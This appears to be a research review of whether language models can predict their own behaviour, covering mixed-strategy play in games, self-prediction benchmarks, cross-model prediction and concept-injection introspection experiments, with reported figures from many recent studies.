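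Foster read 68 of the reasoning replies in full. All 12 from Qwen3.8, all 16 from Gemma 4 and 17 of the 20 from Haiku stated the correct equilibrium mix and then argued for a single move. Some chose the move with the larger equilibrium probability. Others noted that both moves earn the same and picked the one with higher joint earnings. One Gemma 4 reply stated that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

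This isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game, because both moves earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. But if many copies of the model reason the same way, an opponent can learn the pattern and exploit it. Foster estimated that such an opponent could earn 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. In the genetics problem, failing to randomize is a mistake, because matching the true proportions requires a random choice.

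In a second task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose between two letters with given probabilities. Because the prompt supplied the probabilities, this tests whether a model can carry out a mixed strategy, not whether it can predict itself. When the two probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with reasoning each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 46 times with reasoning and 1,450 times without it. Qwen3.8's average distance from the prescribed frequencies rose from 9.1 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it.

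A keyword search of the reasoning found imagined random outcomes, such as a coin landing on one side, in 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies to this task. Yet Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter, even when that letter had a probability of one third, so its imagined draws evidently weren't random.

### Why the stated probability doesn't reach the move

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that the program running a language model randomly picks words, not moves. To play a mixed strategy, a model has to turn the probability it has worked out for each move into the right probabilities for the words of its answer.

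If the model answers immediately and one word determines its move, playing a 70:30 mix at temperature 1 requires a difference of exactly ln(7/3), or about 0.85, between the scores of the two words. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found differences between 3.75 and more than 16 when they asked GPT-4o to sample from various distributions. A difference of 14 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Restoring the 70:30 mix would then take a temperature of about 17, far above the maximum of 2.

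Gu and colleagues note that when a model reasons first, the trace may settle the answer before the model writes it. The wording of the trace varies from run to run, but if every trace ends with the argument that B has the larger probability, the model plays B every time. The move varies only if the arguments do. Gemma 4 and Haiku, for example, varied their moves as Column, with some replies basing the move on the larger probability and others on joint earnings.

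Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, seems to make the problem worse. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit with thinking mode off, it put 66% of its probability on one digit. Its base version, which had no post-training, put at most 13.5% on any digit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) also found that post-trained models playing rock-paper-scissors became more deterministic in some rounds than base models ever did.

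However, reasoning training may not be the main cause. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each stage of training and measured how much probability would have to move for its answers to match the target. This gap was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked. The last stage, which is the closest to reasoning training, widened it the least.

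Scale doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro clearly failed Gu and colleagues' tests of direct sampling, as smaller models did. Larger models were better at the arithmetic needed to turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a sample. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert the number into a random digit, and those with at least 8 billion could also convert it into a draw from a bell curve.

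A different prompt can largely overcome this failure, which Yang and Zhang call a fundamental limitation. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters first and use it to make the choice. Models often added up the characters' numerical codes and used the remainder after division to select an option. With this prompt, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to the accuracy of a real random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, the prompt kept the average score near zero against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Reasoning can therefore help a model to mix if the prompt tells it to produce randomness. A model that accurately predicts its usual play would be wrong about its play under this prompt.

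### Random-number tools and records of past choices

Foster also offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. When he prescribed the probabilities, all six models used the tool almost every time, and their average errors fell from 15–19 points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

In the game, the models had to decide whether randomness was useful. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision, and at k = 4 it played Top as Row 50% of the time, down from 99%. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but only 7% at k = 4 and 8, where it still played Top as Row at least 96% of the time. Although both models had the same tool, a statement such as "I would randomize" would be accurate for Haiku and mostly false for Gemma 4.

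Showing the models their past choices brought most of them close to the prescribed frequencies only when the two probabilities were equal, and even then their moves stayed predictable. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with prescribed probabilities. At 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. For these five models, predicting the opposite of the last choice would be right at least 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for a constant guess. A model that described this habit could therefore show high skill at predicting its own moves.

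When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Nemotron still chose the more likely letter nearly every time. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter only about half as often as they should have. They also tended to use a letter a fixed number of times per sequence. When the target probability was one third, 44 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

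Alternation may also explain an apparent benefit of size. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of matching pennies, with the 50:50 equilibrium stated in the prompt. Llama 3 8B drifted toward one move, while three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters stayed close to 50:50 by alternating. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved all three larger models further from 50:50 and the 8B model slightly closer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average distance was equivalent to both players being about 30 points away from 50:50.

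### Predicting a move and predicting a frequency

None of these experiments asked models to predict their own moves in a separate conversation, but they show that a model's measured accuracy could depend heavily on whether it is asked for a single move or for probabilities. In the genetics problem, a model that predicted "I would choose B" would be right nearly every time. If it instead predicted its stated strategy, "I would choose A 40% of the time," it would be off by about 40 percentage points.

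For Foster's Row player, the conflict is exact. Suppose a model plays Top with probability p for a given prompt. A replay of the game matches the observed move with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

Suppose a model chooses one of two moves with probability p, and an independent replay matches its first move with probability a. The squared error of the equilibrium forecast, "50%", is then (p − ½)², which equals (a − ½)/2, so the forecast gets worse as replays match more often.

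Foster reports a replay score, which is how often two replies to the same prompt agree. The table compares this score with the typical (root-mean-square) error, calculated from his figures for k = 4, of a model that forecasts the equilibrium frequency. In equilibrium, Row plays Top 50% of the time and Column plays Left 25% of the time.

| Model and role | Replay matches, reasoning off | Replay matches, reasoning on | Error of equilibrium forecast, off | Error of equilibrium forecast, on |
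|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Row | 60% | 99% | 22 points | 49 points |
| Gemma 4, Row | 97% | 100% | 48 points | 50 points |
| Nemotron, Row | 55% | 95% | 16 points | 47 points |
| Qwen3.8, Column | 54% | 95% | 34 points | 22 points |
| Gemma 4, Column | 83% | 73% | 37 points | 9 points |
| Nemotron, Column | 56% | 89% | 34 points | 49 points |

With reasoning on, Qwen3.8 as Row would look almost perfectly consistent if it predicted a single move by replaying the game. If it forecast the equilibrium frequency, reasoning would more than double its error. For Gemma 4 as Column, reasoning would instead make single-move predictions less accurate and the equilibrium forecast much more accurate.

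The forecasts in the table assume that a model asked how often it plays each move would state the equilibrium frequencies. It might instead recognize that it nearly always plays Top, though there is some reason to doubt this because models in Blandfort's experiment, which did not involve games, predicted their own rates of behavior poorly.

Asking for a probability is still the better way to score partly random play, but the question must make clear that it is about the model's own behavior, not the ideal strategy. An experimenter could ask, "If you received this exact prompt in 100 separate conversations, in how many would you choose Top?" The experimenter then needs to compare the answer with the model's choices on each version of the prompt separately. Otherwise, Gemma 4 without reasoning could answer "50" at k = 4 and a base prize of $100 and appear to predict its play perfectly, when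 its actual rate was 100% in half the versions and 0% in the rest.

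## A benchmark of self-prediction across model sizes and thinking modes

Zeng and colleagues test how well 18 models predict their own behavior on math problems, coding tasks and other ordinary requests rather than games. Unlike the game experiments above, they measure each model's behavior separately from its predictions and subtract the score a constant guess would get.

### How the benchmark works

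The prompts come from four collections: school math problems, Python functions to complete, requests that might be harmful, and multiple-choice questions that test for social bias. The researchers record what a model does when given a prompt and, for many tasks, an edited version of it. In a separate conversation, they show the model the same text and ask about its behavior. There are nine kinds of question.

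| Question | Constant guess to beat | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|
| Would this edit change your answer? | The more common outcome | 0.50 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? How likely are you to be correct? How confident did you say you were? How likely is a given feature to appear in your answer? | The model's average | 0.25 each |
| Which of three edits would most likely change your answer? Which part of the prompt affects it most? | The most common choice | 0.67 each |
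| What exactly would you answer? Can you write an edit that changes your answer? | None (the baseline is zero) | 1.00 each |

The limits in the last column follow from the definition of skill. Numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a variance of at most 0.25. Always predicting the average therefore gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, and a perfect forecast can't reduce the error by more than that. Averaged over the nine tasks, skill can't exceed about 0.54. Zeng and colleagues compare the totals with a ceiling of 1, which makes models look further from perfect self-prediction than they are.

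In one coding example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that measures how deeply parentheses are nested. Its code called a built-in Python function from a set list in one of five runs, a rate of 0.20, and tracked the maximum by hand in the other four. Asked separately how likely its code was to call one of the listed functions, Opus answered 0.92, treating the built-in function "max" as the standard solution. Its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48, while an uninformative answer of 0.5 would have scored 0.91. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, but if the true rate were 0.92, only about one in 5,000 sets of five runs would have at most one run that used these functions. Opus seems to have predicted how programmers usually write the function instead of how it writes the function itself.

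In another example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would ignore an incorrect note added to a math problem. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so the correct answer, their combined weight, is 623 pounds. The researchers' note gave Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds instead of 498. With the note, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini in all 10, but Claude did so in only 3. Claude's prediction counts as correct, but it is no better evidence of self-knowledge than the other two, since all three models gave much the same explanation.

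To limit costs, the 18-model comparison used one run per prompt, at a temperature of 0 wherever the provider allowed it. An observed rate is then either 0 or 1, which matters less than it might seem. If pᵢ is the true rate for prompt i and qᵢ the forecast, the noise from a single run adds the same amount to the model's error and to the constant guess's error. It therefore cancels out, and for the numerical questions

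expected skill ≈ variance of the pᵢ − average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)².

For the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions the noise doesn't cancel, so random behavior lowers the best skill a model could reach.

### Results by size and thinking mode

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, had the highest total (+0.147), ahead of all the commercial models. Rankings on individual tasks didn't follow general capability either. Some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answers. Zeng and colleagues give exact totals for seven open models.

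| Model | Total skill | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | ±0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.056 | ±0.021 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +0.077 | ±0.015 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +0.107 | ±0.018 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.108 | ±0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.080 | ±0.016 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.147 | ±0.019 |

The larger model did better in both the Llama and Qwen3.5 pairs. However, the Llama models come from different releases, and the difference within Qwen3.5 is only slightly larger than its margin of error. Qwen3 8B, from the previous generation, matched the Qwen3.5 model that has more than four times as many parameters.

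These totals also depend heavily on the two tasks with a baseline of zero, neither of which requires much self-knowledge. A model can predict its exact answer to a math problem by solving the problem, and it can change its answer by editing the question. In one training example, gpt-oss-20b changed "first" to "second" in a question about an annual exhibition. The results are very different when these two tasks are separated from the other seven.

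| Model | Average skill on the two tasks with a zero baseline | Average skill on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.33 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.53 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.46 | −0.027 |

On the seven tasks with a real constant-guess baseline, all three models did slightly or clearly worse than the baseline. The larger models' advantage in the first table could therefore come from the other two tasks. That would require Llama 3.3 70B to beat Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.28 on those two, which is plausible because Qwen3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.32 on output prediction alone. How well the models follow the answer format could also contribute, since an unreadable answer gets the worst possible score.

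Turning on thinking mode raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others. One likely reason is that thinking may make a model's forecast more careful but may also change its answer to the original prompt. For example, GPT-5.5 followed the false note about Alex's weight after reasoning at length about whether the note should override the calculation. A forecast that it would simply do the arithmetic leaves out this reasoning. Thinking can also use up the space for an answer and leave the forecast unreadable.

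The correction for uniform behavior seems to have worked reasonably well. For each of the nine tasks, the researchers compared the models' total skill with a summary of their behavior, such as how often edits changed their answers. Only one of these measures, the share of questions the models answered correctly, was significantly correlated with skill. But with 18 models, a correlation has to be about 0.47 or stronger to be significant, so this check could have missed a moderate relationship. The one significant result could also be chance, because nine independent tests would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

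### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward models for accurate self-predictions. They took training prompts from about 100 other datasets, kept the four test collections separate, and used each model's recorded behavior before training as the correct answers. A readable response earned 0.5 points, plus up to 1 more for accuracy. Training on all the tasks together raised total skill from −0.007 to +0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B, from +0.080 to +0.127 in gpt-oss-20b and from +0.108 to +0.120 in Qwen3 8B. It also raised skill in the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3.

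Much of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format. Before the baseline is subtracted, better predictions account for 88% of the gain in Qwen3 8B's score, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for gpt-oss-20b. Early in training, gpt-oss-20b often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no answer.

On the seven tasks where a constant guess was a real baseline, each of the three trained models had an average skill within 0.002 of zero, so training brought them up to the level of a constant guess but not beyond it. This average hides some successes. All three models beat the constant guess at choosing which of three edits would most likely change their answer, with a skill of +0.07 to +0.11.

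Even training directly on a question gave the models little skill at it. After they were trained only to predict how likely an edit was to change their answer, their skill on that question was −0.014 for Llama, −0.025 for Qwen3 8B and +0.006 for gpt-oss-20b. Llama had still learned to rank edits on new examples resembling its training data. If one random edit changed its answer and another didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model can rank cases correctly and still have no skill if its probabilities are too high or too low overall.

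The researchers also tried supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. For ranking edits, the best examples contained the model's responses to both versions of the prompt, followed by a probability. This form of self-simulation worked only slightly better than examples with just a probability (73% against 71% for Llama, and 76% against 72% for Qwen3 8B). Models trained this way did badly on other self-prediction questions, often because they produced gibberish. Llama's total fell to −0.069 and Qwen3 8B's to −0.019.

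### Predicting another model's behavior

A model with privileged access should predict its own behavior better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to estimate how likely an edit is to change an answer. Qwen3 8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behavior better than Llama itself did. Llama had much less skill before training, so the result may only show that Qwen is better at this kind of question.

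A more evenly matched pair gave the opposite result, with each model predicting its own behavior better than the other model did. In predicting Qwen3 8B's behavior, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and gpt-oss-20b had 0.067, a difference of 0.062. In predicting gpt-oss-20b's behavior, gpt-oss-20b had a skill of 0.125 and Qwen had 0.085, a difference of 0.040.

This advantage has other possible explanations. The two self-prediction scores equal the models' totals over all nine tasks after the same training, so they seem to include output prediction, where a model may get closer to its own answer just by writing in its usual style. Training could also contribute if each model practiced on its own past behavior.

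### Knowing one's usual behavior

Knowing its own most common behavior does not raise a model's skill score. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge directly. Models carried out each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times. Another model then classified each run on 23 habits, such as when the agent asks the user questions and what it does when the user's requirements conflict.

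Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options shuffled. Each model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior for 50.9% of the habits on average, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The table shows the four families with several sizes or product tiers.

| Family | Models, from larger to smaller | Habits reported correctly, out of 23 |
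|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Sol, Terra, Luna | 15, 16, 11 |
| Claude | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 | 13, 15, 8 |
| Qwen 3.7 | Max, Plus, Flash | 10, 11, 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B, 26B, 12B | 10, 9, 12 |

The smallest model did worst in two families and best in the other two. With only 23 habits, chance could change a model's result by about five in either direction, so most of these differences mean little.

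Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. The models' profiles were fairly similar, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical, so a description of the typical AI agent would probably beat 33.3% too, and perhaps 50.9%. Song and colleagues didn't test this, but the comparison would be useful because in Blandfort's study, the rates models predicted for themselves were no closer to their actual rates than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

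Randomness in behavior can't explain most of the mismatches, because comparing the most frequent answer with the most common behavior removes much of that randomness. Some mismatches may be classification errors, since the classifying model agreed with the human majority in only 84% of cases, but many of these self-descriptions are probably wrong.

### Why reasoning helps in some tests and not in others

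In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems. All the models were overconfident, though most gave higher probabilities to the problems they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Claude models were the exception, becoming less overconfident and seemingly better at this distinction as their general capability increased.

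Overconfidence helps explain why models can do better than chance here and still have no skill in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose a model solves half of the problems, and predicts a 0.9 probability of success on each one it solves and 0.8 on each one it fails. It ranks every solved problem above every failed one. But its average squared error is (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.325, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess of 0.5, so its skill is −0.075.

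Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in this experiment because a model could otherwise solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chances. They separately compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on 499 longer software tasks, each of which allowed up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, both in overconfidence and in distinguishing success from failure, although the researchers had expected them to do better. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 was significantly better at this distinction after submitting its answer than at the start, but with medium reasoning it didn't improve significantly.

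*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that reasoning helped models substantially in a game about what different players know. The prompt describes people moving objects between containers and entering or leaving a room. One of the players, sometimes the model itself, must then name the contents of a container to score a point. The model can ask someone, tell someone or pass, and asking or telling deducts half a point.

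In the self-knowledge task, the model itself must name the contents. It should pass if it was in the room when someone last changed them, and ask its teammate if it left while others stayed behind, since its information may be out of date. Always passing or always asking would be right half the time. Without written reasoning, none of the 28 models did notably better than that, and newer models did no better than older ones. With written reasoning, several recent models did as well as people.

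The recent models that failed this task without reasoning could often work out what a teammate knew, but had more trouble recognizing their own ignorance. Still, everything the model needs to know about itself for this task is in the prompt. It can reread the events, find when the character called "You" left the room and deduce what that character missed. Ackerman notes that models often copy parts of the scenario into their reasoning to do this. Opus couldn't learn how often it uses built-in functions by rereading its prompt, because that depends on its training.

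This difference probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Reasoning can help a model draw conclusions from facts it has been given about itself, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks. A model could simulate its own response to find those facts, but this works only if the simulation resembles what it would really do. It often does for a single math answer, but the result of a software task with dozens of tool calls also depends on errors and test results the model hasn't seen yet.

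### How much of this applies to economic games

One-shot games are short enough for a thinking model to play while forecasting, like the problems in the benchmark's output-prediction task, on which untrained models did fairly well. But that task was easy partly because most of its math problems have one correct answer, which a capable model will usually reach both when forecasting and when answering. A prisoner's dilemma has more than one defensible move, and a small change in the model's reasoning can lead it to choose a different one.

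Two of the benchmark's other questions have close equivalents in games. In the first, a model estimates how often a feature appears in its code, which is like estimating how often it would cooperate in 100 separate conversations. Before training, skill on this question was −0.116 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.050 for Qwen3 8B and −0.103 for gpt-oss-20b. In the second, a model predicts whether an edit would change its answer, which is like predicting whether it would switch moves if the lone defector earned 7 points instead of 5. The three models' scores on this question were −0.107, −0.068 and +0.082. None of them beat the constant guess on both questions, so there is little reason to expect them to do so in games.

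The benchmark doesn't show whether reasoning training would improve self-prediction. All three models had already been trained to follow instructions before the first measurement, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded self-prediction directly. Ordinary reasoning training rewards correct answers to math and coding problems and gives no reward for self-prediction.

The wording of the prediction question may matter less than the wording of the game. Zeng and colleagues rephrased five of their questions for six commercial models, and the average score before subtracting the baseline changed by at most 0.02. They did not rephrase the original prompts, and in games, small changes to those prompts can reverse a model's moves. The benchmark's question about edits would be a good test of whether models can predict these reversals. For example, in one version of Foster's game, Gemma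 4's move with reasoning off depended entirely on which option the prompt listed first. An experimenter could ask Gemma 4, in the same mode, whether it would still choose Top if the prompt listed Bottom first, and the correct answer would be no.

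## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model's accuracy in predicting its own moves is no sign of privileged access if another model with the same evidence can predict those moves equally well. This comparison works only for models that play differently. In Li and Shirado's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each cooperated in 3 of 100 games, so predicting defection is equally accurate for both.

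### Training an outsider on the same behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set the standard form of this cross-prediction test in *Looking Inward*. They recorded the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to short prompts, such as continuing a number sequence or choosing between two pieces of business advice. They then trained each model on 30,000 examples to predict a property of its own answers, such as whether its number would be even or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to predict without written reasoning, and the final test used six datasets not used in training.

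The researchers asked the model to predict a property of its answer because, if asked to predict the answer itself, the model could ignore the word "would" and simply answer. Economic games have the same problem, since "I would keep the points" may be a move rather than a prediction. An experimenter could instead ask whether the model would finish with more points than a partner who cooperates.

Before training, the models did about as well as a constant guess for each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained each outsider on the same number of examples of the target model's behavior.

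| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained just by GPT-4o being a better forecaster or by Llama being easier to predict. Averaging the two rows cancels out both of these differences and leaves an advantage of nearly 15 points for self-prediction. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't help much.

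The trained models also learned something about how often they gave each answer, which matters when play is partly random. In a task about the second letter of an animal's name, training reduced the average error of Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the models couldn't have copied the probabilities from them.

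The models' advantage at predicting themselves disappeared on harder questions. When predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the same answer. They could predict whether they would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", but another model could predict this too. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Predicting moves in a repeated game may be more like predicting these changed answers, because in both cases the model is responding to what somebody else has just done.

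GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model did. Binder and colleagues attribute this small advantage to GPT-3.5's weaker general abilities. That would fit an effect of scale, but GPT-3.5 is only one model, from an older generation.

### Similar models and general knowledge about AI

An outsider may predict a model badly because the two behave differently, not because the outsider lacks access to the model's internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore controlled for how similar two models are. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. These versions are close to ideal outsiders for one another because they have almost the same knowledge.

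The researchers took pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, and calculated which sentence each model was more likely to produce. They then asked each model which sentence was better. For every pair of models A and B, they compared A's answers with B's probabilities. If models had privileged access, the match should be closer when A and B are the same model, even after accounting for how similar the models are to each other.

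They found no such effect. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, and the correlations were never above 0.25. Larger models' answers matched the probabilities of other large models more closely, but even among large models, there was no extra match between a model's answers and its own probabilities. Scale can evidently improve a model's answers about behavior without giving it special information about its own behavior.

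The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before such training. The disagreement is about what Binder and colleagues' positive result shows, because a model trained on its own behavior might predict itself no better than a nearly identical model trained on the same examples would. An experiment on games could test this with two versions of one model trained to play differently.

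Later training experiments have mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and each model did as well on claims about the other as the other model did. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent self-prediction advantage in Qwen and Llama. Both experiments tested predictions about the effects of changing a prompt. A model that makes these predictions by simulating its own response has to simulate two responses and compare them, which may be too much to do reliably.

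Blandfort directly tested whether scale or reasoning adds information specific to the model. Across nine behavioral evaluations, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of other models. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behavior (0.35) than the model's own prediction did (0.24). This second comparison is slightly unfair because averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions.

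Blandfort compared six small and mid-sized models with three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on four of the evaluations. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behavior was 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The leading models' predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Turning on reasoning improved self-predictions in two of the three leading models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. Reasoning was set to low effort and the uncertainty is large, so a modest gain in self-knowledge is still possible.

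Blandfort also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. Let r be the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and c the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is then

1 − (r/c)².

This share was about 0.04 for tests of knowledge, where models do poorly on the same subjects, and up to 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. Doing the same calculation before any experiment on games would help the experimenter choose games in which the share is larger. For example, if a model's cooperation rates across games correlated at 0.80 with the average of other models and the limit were 0.95, about 29% of the reliable variation would be its own.

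### Evidence that models know something about themselves

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests. Models predict a particular word of their next answer, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which version of a question led to a given answer, and write clues that a fresh copy of the same model must use to guess a word. Without special training, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). This is evidence of an advantage, but the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models the way Song, Mahowald and Hu did.

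Larger models did not clearly score higher. On the ethical dilemmas, Hermes 4 (405 billion parameters) scored 54% and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) scored 70%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored about 63%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but more consistent advantage in models' explanations. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed.

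A model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, depending on the model family. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically clear in all five families, but the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% as much benefit. Explanations of answers to moral dilemmas, the questions closest to economic games, helped least, removing only 6% of the errors on average.

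In the Qwen3 family, explanations became steadily more useful as model size increased. The commercial models showed no clear trend, and stronger reasoning settings helped little. Gemma 3, the only family without reasoning models, had the smallest advantage over outsiders, at 1.7 points compared with 2.3 to 4.3 for the rest. Mayne and colleagues note that reasoning models may benefit from access to their own written reasoning. That would be a real advantage over an outsider, but reading a record of their reasoning is different from predicting their own behavior in advance.

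A model can also learn to report preferences that are not stated in its training data. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, chose between apartments using random weights for five features, including ceiling height and natural light. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

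In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices implied. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about apartments can't explain the result. Training the models to report the weights for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. GPT-4o's reports were no more accurate than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

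The same method would suit economic games. Suppose a model values its own points at 1 each and other players' points at w each. In Li and Shirado's dilemma, a model that cooperates gives up 100 points and its partner gains 200, so it should cooperate if w is above 1/2. In their public-goods game, a model that contributes gives up 50 points and the other three players gain 150 in total, so it should contribute if w is above 1/3. A model with w = 0.4 would defect in the first game and contribute in the second. If it could report w accurately, it could predict both moves even if it had never named either one during training.

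This would still not settle whether the models have privileged access, because Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models with versions that had never seen the choices. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that reads the same choices and estimates the weights from them.

### Reports of internal states

Some experiments test self-knowledge by altering a model's internal activity instead of comparing its predictions with another model's. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had affected any text from which they could have inferred it. These two were the most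 capable models tested and generally did best, but how developers had trained the models to respond also made a large difference.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that the yes-or-no question doesn't work for small models. In Llama 8B, injecting a concept made "yes" more likely, but it did so just as much when the question was whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The researchers therefore injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. With five sentences, the 1B model did no better than chance (20%), the 3B model was right about 65% of the time and the 8B model about 88%.

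These figures come from the best combination of injection strength and location for each model. Averaged over all combinations in a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the three models scored 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%. The models rank in the same order, but the effect of size is much smaller. Training mattered more than size, raising the 1B model's average to 60.6%, far above the untrained 8B model's.

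Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even successful detection falls short of introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning the answer can't be recovered from the prompt alone. Second, the model must represent something about its own state, such as the fact that something has altered it, and not merely be affected by that state. A program that prints a warning whenever a number gets too large detects a change without representing it in this sense.

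To test the interpretation, Singh and colleagues added trials that used a prompt to push the model toward a concept, without changing its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injection from prompting. The models may therefore have detected something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

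It is also unclear how much this ability would help a model predict its moves. A concept injected into one sentence is present while the model answers, but as Blandfort points out, a tendency to cooperate in 60% of games exists only across many answers. A model could report a momentary state very accurately and still have no estimate of that percentage.

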